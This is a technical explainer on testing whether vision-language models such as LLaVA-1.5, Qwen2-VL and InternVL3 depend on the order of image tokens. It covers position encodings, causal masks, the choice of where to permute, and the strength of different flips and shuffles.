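# Permuting visual tokens to test whether multimodal models depend on image token order

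## How an image becomes a sequence, and where position is recorded

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. Open models of this type usually have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model, called the language backbone, writes the answer. The backbone processes a single sequence of tokens, which are vectors that ordinarily represent words or pieces of words. A picture has no first or last piece, so the designers have to choose an order, usually row by row from the top. A permutation test changes that order and leaves the rest of the input alone. If the answers to a set of questions hardly change, the backbone depended little on the order for those questions.

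### One image through LLaVA-1.5

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which uses a single trainable matrix to connect CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, an open chat model. Within months, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image size to 336 by 336 pixels.

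Take a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. The software pads it to a square and then resizes the square to 336 by 336, a step that *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) documents. The encoder cuts the result into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. For an image of H by W pixels and patches P pixels wide, the number of patches is

N = H × W / P²

which here gives 336 × 336 / 14² = 576, a grid of 24 by 24. (For this photograph 6 of the 24 rows, or 144 patches, hold nothing but padding.)

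The encoder is a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It maps the pixels of each patch to a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. The results pass through a stack of attention layers, where each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of the vectors of other tokens. In this encoder every patch can draw on every other patch, so by the last layer a patch's vector describes much more than its own 14 by 14 pixels. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) decoded the intermediate vectors of LLaVA-1.5's encoder into words, layer by layer. The earliest layers gave mostly punctuation, blanks and other meaningless tokens. Words for local features such as colour and texture became more common from layer 5, peaked at around layer 15 and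 then dropped suddenly as object names replaced them.

The connector then produces the visual tokens. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), it turns a table of 576 × 1,024 numbers into one of 576 × 5,120, where 5,120 is the width of the larger of the two LLaVA-1.5 backbones. It applies the same function to each token separately, so the number of tokens stays at 576 and no information passes between them.

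The backbone then receives a single sequence containing a system message, the 576 visual tokens, and the question, followed by the words of the answer as it produces them. Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question when training the original LLaVA. At inference, the image usually comes first, and that order is assumed from here on.

### Raster order

The 576 tokens enter the sequence in raster order, left to right within a row and rows from top to bottom. Counting rows, columns and tokens from zero,

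index = 24 × row + column

The patch in row 5, column 10 has index 130, its right-hand neighbour has index 131, and the patch directly below it has index 154. Horizontal neighbours are thus 1 apart in the sequence and vertical neighbours 24 apart, although both pairs touch in the picture. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this "spatial locality loss" in *C2RoPE*. Conversely, patches from opposite edges of the picture can be adjacent in the sequence, as with index 143, the last patch of row 5, and index 144, the first patch of row 6.

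### The causal mask

Language models of this kind produce text one token at a time, and during training they must not look ahead. The causal mask enforces this. Each token i has a query vector and each token j a key vector, and their product gives a score s(i, j). The mask adds minus infinity to the score wherever j comes after i, as *StableMask* (2024) sets out, and the softmax function then turns the remaining scores into weights that sum to 1:

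a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / [exp s(i, 0) + exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, i)], for j ≤ i

In the backbone, the patch in row 5, column 10 (counting from zero) can therefore attend to the five full rows above it (120 patches), the ten patches to its left and itself, but not to the other 445 patches. The top-left patch can attend only to itself and the system message, while the bottom-right patch can attend to the whole image. Question tokens come after the image, so they can attend to all 576 patches.

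A causal mask can give a model a good deal of information about token order, even without position encodings. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) restates the standard result that, with neither a mask nor position encodings, rearranging the inputs to attention only rearranges the outputs in the same way. With a causal mask this no longer holds. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained text models of 1.3 billion parameters with the mask but no position encoding. These reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for models with learned position embeddings (lower perplexity means better text prediction). In the same comparison without a mask, the perplexities were 147.18 and 4.06. The researchers conjecture that a masked model can in effect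 count the tokens before each token.

The formula shows how such a count could arise. If all scores are equal, the token at index 0 gives the only token available to it a weight of 1, the token at index 9 gives each of ten tokens a weight of 1/10, and the token at index 99 gives each of a hundred a weight of 1/100. The number of terms in the denominator depends on the token's position even if the scores do not. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured this effect of absolute position in three text models. Removing the mask cut it to between 9% and 35% of its former size. The effect was heavily concentrated in the first five tokens and small after the first 25. In LLaVA-1.5, a system message of a few dozen tokens comes before the image, so the count is probably a weak cue for visual tokens. The mask likely affects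 them more by limiting which other patches each of them can draw on.

### One-dimensional RoPE

LLaVA-1.5's backbone also has an explicit position encoding, rotary position embedding or RoPE. Every token gets a position ID, here simply its slot number in the sequence. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the position ID. Some pairs turn fast and others very slowly. Write q(i) for the query of token i, k(j) for the key of token j, m(i) and m(j) for their position IDs, and R(m) for the rotation of all pairs at ID m. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

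s(i, j) = [R(m(i)) q(i)]ᵀ [R(m(j)) k(j)] = q(i)ᵀ R(m(j) − m(i)) k(j)

The two rotations partly cancel, and only the difference between the position IDs is left. Adding 1,000 to every ID would change nothing.

For a pair that turns by 0.1 radians per position, with query and key both equal to (1, 0), the score is the cosine of 0.1 times the difference in position IDs. The score between the patch at index 130 and its right-hand neighbour is cos 0.1, about 0.995, and the score between the same patch and the one below it is cos 2.4, about −0.74. The patch below gets the same rotation as a word 24 places away in a text. In a pair that turns by only 0.001 radians per position, both scores are practically 1, so the two neighbours are indistinguishable.

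The difference between two position IDs also doesn't determine the direction from one token to the other in the image. A difference of 20 can mean 20 columns to the right, or one row down and four columns to the left. RoPE alone can't distinguish these cases, though a backbone could still learn to tell them apart with help from the tokens' content.

RoPE also sets the distance between the image and the question. The bottom-right patch is the visual token nearest to the first word of the question, and the top-left patch is 575 positions farther away. In LLaVA-3D, a relative of LLaVA for three-dimensional scenes, Ye and colleagues found that information flowed from image to instruction mostly through a small group of tokens at the lower right. They attribute this to RoPE weakening attention over distance, but that explanation may be too simple for a deep network. *On the Emergence of Position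 Bias in Transformers* (2025), a theoretical analysis, derives only a modest decay from RoPE and shows that the causal mask counteracts it by increasing the influence of earlier tokens over several layers.

### M-RoPE: separate numbers for time, height and width

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, replaced the single position ID with three coordinates. Multimodal RoPE, or M-RoPE, gives each token a triple (t, h, w) for time, height and width, and assigns every rotating pair to one of these three axes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, write the score in the same form as before:

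s(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ R(t(j) − t(i), h(j) − h(i), w(j) − w(i)) k(j)

All tokens of one image share the same t, while h varies with the token's row and w with its column. A text token has three identical coordinates, so for pure text M-RoPE reduces to ordinary RoPE. After an image, numbering resumes at one more than the highest coordinate used so far.

For the same 336 by 336 picture, Qwen2-VL merges each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, which leaves a 12 by 12 grid of 144 tokens. If ten text tokens with IDs 0 to 9 come first, the top-left visual token has coordinates (10, 10, 10), and the one in row 5, column 3 has (10, 15, 13). Its right-hand neighbour has (10, 15, 14), a difference of (0, 0, 1), and the token below has (10, 16, 13), a difference of (0, 1, 0), so vertical neighbours are now as close as horizontal ones. The bottom-right token has (10, 21, 21), so the next text token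 gets 22 on all three axes, whereas one-dimensional numbering would give it 154.

The three axes get unequal shares of the rotating pairs. *GIRAFFE* (2024) gives the ratio for time, height and width as 2:3:3, or 16, 24 and 24 pairs in an attention head with 64. In the original layout, each axis had its own band of rotation speeds. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version that interleaves the axes, so each has both fast and slow pairs.

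In LLaVA-1.5, a token that moves to a new slot in the sequence takes on that slot's position ID. With M-RoPE, a token's slot still determines which other tokens it can attend to under the causal mask, but its position coordinates are a separate input, so an experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

### Three routes from location to answer

Suppose a model is asked whether the cup is to the left of the plate. Information about the cup's location can reach the answer through the content of the visual tokens, their position IDs and the causal mask.

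The content route begins in the encoder, before the language model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues started with position embeddings that held no information about the two-dimensional grid. After training, embeddings of nearby patches resembled each other, and so did embeddings within a row or a column. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 577 position embeddings, 576 for patches and one for a summary token. When Li and colleagues projected them onto a plane, the grid's rows and columns were visible. Both findings concern the input to the encoder's first layer. They make it plausible that a visual token still carries some information about its patch's position when it leaves the connector, but they don't show how much it carries or whether the backbone uses it.

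Every attention layer of the backbone uses the position ID to rotate queries and keys, which changes the attention scores between patches and between patches and words.

The causal mask conveys order less directly. In the backbone's first layer, a question token can attend to all the visual tokens whatever their order, and without RoPE their weighted sum would be the same for any arrangement. A visual token, however, cannot attend to the ones after it, so its output from that layer depends on the order. The order therefore affects the question token from the second layer on, when it attends to these outputs.

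Suppose an experimenter shuffles the visual tokens after the connector, and the token from the top-left corner lands in the last of the 576 slots. Its vector is unchanged, including any trace of the corner that the encoder left in it. But in LLaVA-1.5 its position ID is now 575 higher, next to the question, and it can attend to all the other patches, whereas before it could attend to none of them. The shuffle therefore preserves any position information in the vectors but scrambles the position IDs and changes which patches each token can attend to.

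In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran their test at this point in LLaVA-1.5, between the connector and the language backbone. Such a test shows only whether the backbone needs the visual tokens in the right order when they still carry whatever location information the encoder gave them.

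## Choosing where to apply the permutation

Qi and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens after the connector. An experimenter could instead scramble pieces of the image before the vision encoder processes it, or leave every token in its slot and permute only the position IDs attached to the tokens. Scrambling the image tests whether the whole model, including the encoder, depends on the image's layout. Shuffling the tokens tests whether the language backbone depends on their order after the encoder has processed an intact image. Permuting the position IDs tests only whether the backbone uses those IDs.

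Confusing a token shuffle with an image scramble can make results appear contradictory. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, applied both to the same three LLaVA models. They describe the models as permutation invariant after the token shuffle and as sensitive to spatial structure after the image scramble. Both descriptions can be true, because the scramble also changes the vectors that the encoder produces.

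### When a shuffle cannot change the answer

Take one word of the question, and suppose for now that the backbone has neither a position encoding nor a causal mask. The word has a query q, a row of d numbers. Let the rows of a matrix K be the keys of the N visual tokens, and the rows of V their values, the vectors that attention mixes. Leaving out the text tokens, which stay where they are, the attention output for the word is

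o = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying K by P reorders its rows, and the transpose Pᵀ reverses the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. A token shuffle replaces K with PK and V with PV. The scores then come out in the new order, and so do the softmax weights:

softmax(q (PK)ᵀ / √d) PV = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) PᵀP V = o

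Each value keeps its old weight, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The word's output is therefore invariant, meaning it is the same for every order of the visual tokens.

The visual tokens' own outputs are only equivariant: they are the same vectors as before, in the new order. This is the standard result mentioned earlier, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves it in matrix form, with the tokens as the rows of X:

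Attention(PX) = P Attention(X)

The two properties differ because a visual token takes its query along to its new slot, whereas the question word stays put. A whole backbone needs both. Equivariance ensures that the second layer receives the same visual vectors as before, merely reordered, and the other parts of a layer process each token separately, so they preserve this. Invariance then gives the question word the same output again. Repeating the argument through every layer, the model's answer cannot change. (A causal mask among the text tokens does no harm here. Only a mask among the visual tokens breaks the argument.)

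Any effect of a token shuffle on the answer must therefore enter through the position IDs or the mask. Removing only the position encoding isn't enough, because a causal mask alone breaks permutation equivariance, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small model that uses RoPE in some layers and no position encoding in others. It calls the visual tokens permutation-equivariant in the layers without RoPE, which would be wrong if the causal mask applies there too. To make a language model give the same output for any order of a set of inputs, *Set-LLM* (2025) had to replace both the sequential position encoding and the causal mask with order-independent versions.

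LLaVA has both, so it is not invariant in this strict sense. Lee and colleagues call it permutation invariant, by which they mean that its average benchmark scores fell only a little. This result is specific to the questions they tested, and many individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

### Separating the mask from the position IDs

A token's slot in the sequence determines which other tokens the mask lets it attend to, and its position ID determines its rotation. An ordinary token shuffle in LLaVA-1.5 changes both the slot and the ID of each token it moves. Moving the tokens together with their original IDs changes only the mask's effect, while moving the IDs and leaving the tokens in place changes only the rotations.

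The matrix form makes the mask's part explicit. Let S hold all the scores, rotations included, and let M be the mask, with zeros where attention is allowed and −∞ elsewhere. When the tokens move together with their IDs,

softmax(P S Pᵀ + M) PV = P softmax(S + PᵀMP) V

On the right-hand side, the tokens keep their original order and only the mask is permuted. Shuffling tokens together with their IDs is therefore the same as leaving the image alone and changing which patches can attend to which.

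In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran all three variants on open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 series, using both shuffled and mirrored orders. They call the variant "order-only" when tokens move but keep their IDs, and "id-only" when only the IDs move.

A picture with four patches shows the difference. The patches are A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and a question word follows them with ID 4. The permutation swaps A and D. Each entry below lists the other visual tokens that a token can attend to, with the relative distance in parentheses. This distance is the attending token's ID minus the ID of the token it attends to.

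| Case | Sequence, with IDs | A attends to | B attends to | C attends to | D attends to | Question word attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A0 B1 C2 D3 | none | A (1) | A (2), B (1) | A (3), B (2), C (1) | A (4), B (3), C (2), D (1) |
| Token shuffle, IDs stay with slots | D0 B1 C2 A3 | B (2), C (1), D (3) | D (1) | B (1), D (2) | none | A (1), B (3), C (2), D (4) |
| Tokens move with their IDs | D3 B1 C2 A0 | B (−1), C (−2), D (−3) | D (−2) | B (1), D (−1) | none | A (4), B (3), C (2), D (1) |
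| Only IDs move | A3 B1 C2 D0 | none | A (−2) | A (−1), B (1) | A (−3), B (−1), C (−2) | A (1), B (3), C (2), D (4) |

When the tokens keep their IDs, the question word stays at its original distance from every patch and is affected only because the patches have attended to different patches. Patch A, which could attend to no other patch, can now attend to all of them, and D, which could attend to all the others, can now attend to none. When only the IDs move, each patch can attend to the same patches as before, but at different distances.

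Both separated versions produce negative distances, which don't occur in normal use of a backbone with one-dimensional RoPE because each token attends only backwards, to tokens with lower IDs. The ordinary token shuffle doesn't produce them. A large effect from either separated version may therefore mean that the model handles unfamiliar distances poorly, not that it was using the original ones.

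M-RoPE tolerates horizontal reordering better than vertical reordering. In raster order, a visual token can attend to tokens in higher rows that are to its left or right, so width differences of both signs are normal. But it never attends to a visual token in a lower row. If an experimenter reorders the rows and the tokens keep their coordinates, the backbone must process height differences of a sign that doesn't normally occur within an image.

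These complications matter less if shuffling the tokens doesn't change the answers. An ordinary shuffle disturbs the mask and the IDs together, so unchanged answers suggest that the model needed neither for those questions, unless the two effects cancel. The separate runs are worth doing mainly when the joint shuffle changes answers.

The effects of permuting position IDs and token order need not add up. Cui and colleagues removed the column information from the encoder's position code, which reduced accuracy on left–right questions to near chance. They then mirrored the visual tokens from left to right in the backbone, using the few questions that the model still answered correctly for both the picture and its mirror image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the position IDs changed 3 of 47 answers, mirroring the token order changed 12, and mirroring both changed 14. In InternVL3-2B, the counts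 were 9, 13 and 13 out of 44, so mirroring both changed no more answers than mirroring the order alone. With so few questions and such low accuracy, some of these changes may have occurred only because the edits disrupted the model generally.

Without position encoding, a causal mask is more likely to give a model a crude preference for early or late visual tokens than usable information about the image's layout. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports an experiment with training data in which the relevant item tended to appear at particular positions. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models could learn a preference for the beginning of the sequence but not for the end. With RoPE, they learned both, with or without a mask.

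### What a position-ID shuffle combines

Permuting the IDs changes the rotations between patches and also the rotations between patches and question words. A natural follow-up is to change one and keep the other, but no single set of IDs can do this completely. In their study of M-RoPE, Liu and colleagues show why. With R for the rotation, as before, write p(a) and p(b) for the coordinates of two patches and p(x) for those of a word. Then

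R(p(b) − p(a)) = R(p(a) − p(x))ᵀ R(p(b) − p(x))

If the word has the same rotation to both patches, the right-hand side is a rotation multiplied by its own inverse, which is the identity. Removing location from the attention between words and patches therefore also removes it from the attention between patches. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using one set of coordinates when a word attends to a patch and another when a patch attends to a patch. An experimenter could use the same method to shuffle the IDs for only one of these two types of attention.

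A position-ID shuffle can also be too weak to show anything. In Qwen2.5-VL, the width coordinate controls the slowest rotations, which turn at most 0.000178 radians per position. For an image 36 visual tokens wide, Cui and colleagues calculated that mirroring the width IDs changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. The cosine of 0.0062 radians is 0.99998, so the attention scores barely change, and unchanged answers are weak evidence about whether the backbone would respond to a larger change. In InternVL3-2B, which uses one-dimensional RoPE, the corresponding edit changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average. Because the size of the change can differ this much between models, it is worth calculating before running an ID test.

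### Why an image scramble is a different experiment

An image scramble cuts the picture into pieces and rearranges them before the encoder processes it. Lee and colleagues used grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 pieces per side. LLaVA-1.5 divides its resized picture into 24 by 24 patches, which form 1,104 pairs that share an edge. If the cuts are made on this resized picture, a 2 by 2 grid separates 48 of these pairs (4%), a 4 by 4 grid separates 144 (13%) and an 8 by 8 grid separates 336 (30%). The cuts also split every object, letter or line they cross.

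The finest grid also cuts through individual patches. Its pieces are 24 pixels wide and the patches are 14, so 12 of the 13 cuts in each direction run through patches, and a single patch ends up with pixels from unrelated parts of the picture. For LLaVA-OneVision, a later model in the series, even the coarsest grid cuts through patches, because the model's 729 visual tokens form a 27 by 27 grid, which none of the four sizes divides evenly. Lee and colleagues find this model sensitive to scrambled charts and diagrams, but some of the loss may come from cut patches.

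Scrambling the image changes more than token order, even when the cuts follow patch borders exactly. The encoder computes each patch's vector using all the other patches, so rearranging them changes every vector, even when a patch's own pixels are intact. The encoder also adds a position code for each piece's new location. And since the encoder wasn't trained on scrambled images, the whole input is unfamiliar.

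In LLaVA-1.5, the two experiments are separated by the point where the encoder adds its position embeddings. Swapping two patch vectors just before that addition scrambles the image. Swapping them just after it, between the encoder and the connector, or after the connector gives the backbone the same sequence in all three cases, apart from rounding errors. This is because the encoder's attention has no causal mask, which makes the encoder permutation-equivariant once the position embeddings are part of the vectors, and the connector processes each token separately.

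The results of scrambling an image are easiest to interpret when the model answers as well as before, because this means the questions did not require the arrangement of the pieces. A drop in accuracy may come from broken objects, unfamiliar input to the encoder, the new locations or the new order in the backbone, and we can't tell which from the scramble alone.

An experimenter can also permute only the encoder's position code. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, shuffled these codes, and Cui and colleagues mirrored them. This keeps the objects in the picture whole and leaves the slots and IDs in the backbone unchanged. It tests how much the answer depends on the location information that tokens keep when they are shuffled. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that background tokens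 hold some of this information too, as well as the tokens of the objects in question.

### Implementation traps

Many mistakes come from software that assigns the IDs automatically. LLaVA-style code first reserves identical placeholders for the image and later fills them with visual tokens, so permuting the placeholders does nothing. Permuting the visual tokens before they fill the placeholders gives the ordinary token shuffle, in which IDs stay with the slots. To make tokens keep their IDs when they move, the experimenter has to override the automatic numbering. Cui and colleagues replaced the function that computes the coordinates in the Qwen models and passed explicit IDs to InternVL3. They warn that later versions of the software library moved some of this logic, so an override that works in one version may not work in the next.

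The text tokens' IDs should stay as they are. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp, a set of photographs of object pairs with four possible answers per question. Accuracy was 86.65% originally and 81.16% after a shuffle of the visual tokens' IDs on all three axes. When the shuffle included the text tokens, it fell to 2.92%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, and the result says nothing about its spatial ability. (A table caption in the study describes the milder edit as one to text tokens only, but the discussion treats it as an edit to visual tokens, which also fits the numbers better.)

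If all visual tokens are given the same position ID instead of having their IDs shuffled, the result can depend on which ID is chosen. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on What'sUp was 98.66% with the original IDs, 97.81% when every visual token had the first token's ID, and 0% when every visual token had the last token's ID. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the last position has a special role in training. Shuffling the IDs within the image avoids this choice because it uses the same set of IDs and leaves the numbering of the following text unchanged.

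The prompt's layout also affects the test. When Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) put the question before the image in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to every question on all three of their benchmarks. A shuffle test in that layout would show perfect robustness simply because the model always gives the same answer.

Some models insert a separator token at the end of every row of patches. Shuffling the separators along with the patches removes the row boundaries as well as the patch order. The original row lengths are preserved if the separators stay in place and only the patches are shuffled. Either choice is defensible, but the write-up has to state which was used. Leaving the separators fixed tests more directly whether patch order matters.

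Shuffling takes more care in models that cut large images into tiles. By default, InternVL3 splits a picture into up to 12 tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, with 256 visual tokens for each, or up to 3,328 in total. If the shuffle skips the thumbnail, the input still contains a small, correctly ordered copy of the picture. Shuffling within tiles also tests something different from shuffling the tiles themselves. The encoder processes each tile separately, so a token's vector may contain information about where the patch was in its tile, but the encoder's position code doesn't indicate which tile it came from. The backbone has to get that from the token order or the image content. When Cui and colleagues split pictures into two side-by-side tiles without a thumbnail, InternVL3-2B answered 66.7% of left–right questions correctly. Swapping the two tiles lowered this to 63.0%. With the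 default tiles and thumbnail, mirroring the order changed only 2.8% of the answers the model had got right for both a picture and its mirror image. The researchers ran InternVL3 with a single tile to keep the main comparisons simple.

In the Qwen models, permuting individual patch vectors before the 2 by 2 merger would mix parts of different blocks into the same token, so a token shuffle has to come after the merger.

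In Qwen3-VL, a mechanism called DeepStack takes features from intermediate encoder layers and feeds them into several early layers of the backbone, at the visual tokens' positions. If an experimenter shuffles only the input tokens, each one later receives features from a different patch. The resulting drop in performance would look like sensitivity to order but come from mismatched content. Cui and colleagues avoided this by applying the same reordering to the DeepStack features.

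Two checks catch most of these errors. First, the modified code must reproduce the original outputs when the permutation moves nothing, which Cui and colleagues confirmed before their experiments. The second check follows from the derivation above. It removes the causal mask between visual tokens and moves the tokens together with their IDs and any DeepStack features. The model may answer badly under this unfamiliar mask, but its output must be the same for every order, apart from rounding. If it isn't, something in the code is still tied to the old slots.

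### The sites compared

| Site | What changes | What stays | What may be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scramble, before the encoder | Objects that cross the cuts, the visual tokens' vectors, the encoder position of each piece, its slot and ID in the backbone | The pixels within each piece, the question | Unchanged answers: the questions did not need the arrangement of the pieces. Changed answers: the cause could be in the encoder or the backbone |
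| Permuted position code in the encoder | The location information in the visual tokens' vectors | The pixels, the slots and IDs in the backbone | Whether answers depend on the encoder's position code, with disruption of the encoder as a rival explanation |
| Token shuffle after the connector, IDs tied to slots | Which patches can attend to which, and all rotations that involve moved tokens | The visual tokens' vectors, including any location information in them | Whether the backbone needs the order of the tokens in addition to their content. An effect may come from the mask or the IDs |
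| Token shuffle after the connector, IDs move with tokens | Which patches can attend to which | The vectors and all rotations | Whether the order matters through the mask, subject to unfamiliar negative distances |
| Position-ID shuffle | The rotations between patches and between patches and words | The vectors, the slots, what each token can attend to | Whether the backbone uses the visual tokens' IDs, provided that the angles change enough |

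## Choosing between a shuffle, a flip and a reversal

Qi et al. and Lee et al. both shuffled LLaVA's visual tokens at random. A random shuffle is easy to program, but it supports only the vague prediction that accuracy should fall if the model uses token order. Flips and reversals allow sharper predictions because they move every token to a definite new place in the grid. All three are applied here by reordering the tokens while the position IDs stay with their slots.

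### A catalogue of permutations

On LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, the token in row r and column c, both numbered from 0 to 23, starts in slot 24r + c. A horizontal flip reverses every row and moves the token to slot 24r + (23 − c). The token stays in its row and keeps the same neighbours, but its left and right neighbours switch sides. A vertical flip reverses the order of the rows without changing the order within them, so the token moves to slot 24(23 − r) + c.

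A transpose exchanges rows and columns. The token at row r and column c moves to slot 24c + r, so the sequence runs down the first column of the picture, then down the second. "Left of" becomes "above", and vice versa. These predictions apply only to square grids, because the transposed sequence of any other grid doesn't divide into rows of the original length.

A full reversal puts the last token first. Since 575 = 24 × 23 + 23, the new slot is

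575 − (24r + c) = 24(23 − r) + (23 − c)

The right-hand side is the slot for row 23 − r and column 23 − c. Reversing raster order therefore rotates the grid by 180 degrees, which swaps left with right and top with bottom. A horizontal flip followed by a vertical one gives the same result. The same is true of any rectangular grid.

A shuffle follows no fixed formula, and a full shuffle can send any token to any position. A shuffle within rows keeps each token in its row but randomizes its column. A shuffle within blocks, say of 4 by 4 tokens, keeps each token's approximate row and column but scrambles the arrangement inside each block. Moving whole blocks to random places preserves the arrangement inside each block but not the blocks' locations in the image.

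In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on other patch orders, including a spiral and a "snake" that reverses every other row. These are less useful for testing a model that is already trained. A snake swaps left and right in only half of the rows, so we can't make a consistent prediction about a cup and a plate.

### How strong each permutation is

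Two numbers describe how far a permutation departs from raster order. The first is the share of token pairs whose order it reverses. Under the causal mask, reversing a pair also changes which token can attend to the other. The second is the mean displacement, the average number of positions a token moves. In LLaVA-1.5, this is also the average change in a patch's distance from the question.

The grid has 576 × 575 / 2 = 165,600 pairs of tokens. A horizontal flip reverses the order of only the pairs within the same row. Each row has 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, so the flip reverses 24 × 276 = 6,624 pairs, or 4% of the total. A token in column c, counting from 0, moves |23 − 2c| slots, which ranges from 23 at either end of the row to 1 in the two middle columns and averages 12.

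A transpose reverses the order of two tokens only if one is above and to the right of the other. There are 276 ways to choose two of the 24 rows and 276 ways to choose two of the 24 columns. Each combination contains exactly one such pair, so the transpose reverses 276 × 276 = 76,176 pairs, or 46% of the total. A token in row r and column c moves |(24c + r) − (24r + c)| = 23 × |c − r| slots. The average of |c − r| is 575/72, or about 7.99, so the mean displacement is about 184 slots.

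A random shuffle of n tokens reverses half of all pairs on average, or n(n − 1)/4 pairs, as Pinsky (2025) notes in *The inversion statistic in derangements and in other permutations*. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, give the expected total displacement as (n − 1)(n + 1)/3, which is an average of 192 slots per token for 576 tokens. Their variance formula implies that this average has a standard deviation of about 5 slots, so shuffles from different random seeds move tokens almost the same average distance.

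The last column of the table gives the proportion of the 1,104 edge-sharing pairs of patches that still share an edge after rearrangement. All figures for shuffles are averages.

| Permutation | Pairs reversed | Mean displacement (slots) | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 4% | 12 | 100% |
| Half-row shift (columns move 12 places and wrap around) | 2% | 12 | 98% |
| Transpose | 46% | 184 | 100% |
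| Vertical flip | 96% | 288 | 100% |
| Full reversal | 100% | 288 | 100% |
| Shuffle within rows | 2% | 8 | 6% |
| Shuffle within 2 by 2 blocks | 3% | 12 | 41% |
| Shuffle within 4 by 4 blocks | 8% | 30 | 16% |
| Shuffle within 8 by 8 blocks | 16% | 63 | 5% |
| Shuffle within 12 by 12 blocks | 25% | 96 | 2% |
| Whole 4 by 4 blocks move at random | 48% | 188 | 79% |
| Full random shuffle | 50% | 192 | 0.7% |

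A vertical flip is stronger than a random shuffle by the first two measures, but it keeps all neighbours together, while the shuffle separates nearly all of them. One number is therefore not enough to compare them. Research on scrambled text has the same problem, so *Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) uses separate measures for the average distance characters move and the overlap in adjacent character pairs.

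The vertical flip moves tokens much farther than the horizontal flip (288 slots versus 12) because the slots are numbered in one dimension. With M-RoPE on a grid of this size, each flip would change one coordinate by 12 on average. The vertical flip would still reverse the order of 96% of token pairs under the causal mask.

In LLaVA-1.5, a vertical flip or a reversal moves the top of the picture next to the question and the bottom far away from it, which may matter even for a question that has nothing to do with layout. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one model with raster order and one with the reverse. They pasted an object at different places in a picture and asked whether it was there. The raster model gave 1,013 correct answers for the top-left corner and more than 1,500 for many places in the lower third. The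 reversed model did better in the upper part. Each model was trained on its own order, so the result doesn't show what a reversal does at inference, but it makes it plausible that a reversal affects answers partly by changing the distance from the question. A horizontal flip changes that distance by at most 23 slots.

### Why flips are more informative

After a horizontal token flip, the content of the cup's tokens may still indicate the cup's original side, but their slots and position IDs now belong to the other side. In this cue conflict, a model that gets location from the slots should swap left and right in its answer, while one that gets it from token content should answer as before.

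On yes/no questions that the model answers correctly with the original order, accuracy after the flip should stay near 100% if the model relies on content, fall towards 0% if it relies on slots, and end up around 50% if the flip merely disrupts its processing. Accuracy far below chance therefore indicates that the model reads location from slots. A random shuffle can't produce that result. It can lower accuracy to the level of guessing, but the loss looks the same whether the model has lost the objects' locations or handles unfamiliar input poorly. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025), on a model for three-dimensional scenes, reports scores 3.4 to 5.3 points lower when the tokens of video frames came in a new random order at every pass. This shows that the order mattered, but not what the model used it for.

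Questions with more than two options make it easier to tell a swap from confusion. What'sUp offers left, right, on and under, so an answer that changes at random goes to the opposite side one time in three. Cui and colleagues used this benchmark to compare mirrored and random permutations of the encoder's position code. In the Qwen models, 72–91% of the left–right answers that changed under the mirror went to the opposite side, compared with 3–39% under random permutations. The separation was less clear in InternVL3-2B, where the shares were 96% and 40–84%. Because the edit was in the encoder, these figures don't show how the backbone uses slots. They do show that a model can swap left and right cleanly when the location information it relies on is mirrored, which makes the absence of swaps after a token flip meaningful.

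Even a clean swap doesn't prove that a model represents the full mirrored layout. Cui and colleagues also shifted the encoder's columns by half the width of the grid, and 67–97% of the changed answers again went to the opposite side. This shift exchanges the left and right halves of the picture, so it reverses the order of two objects on opposite sides of the midline. Two objects in the same half both move to the other half but keep their order. A model that relies only on which half one object is in would therefore change its answer in both cases, while a model that compares the two objects' positions would change it only in the first. Testing the half-width shift on both kinds of picture can distinguish these strategies.

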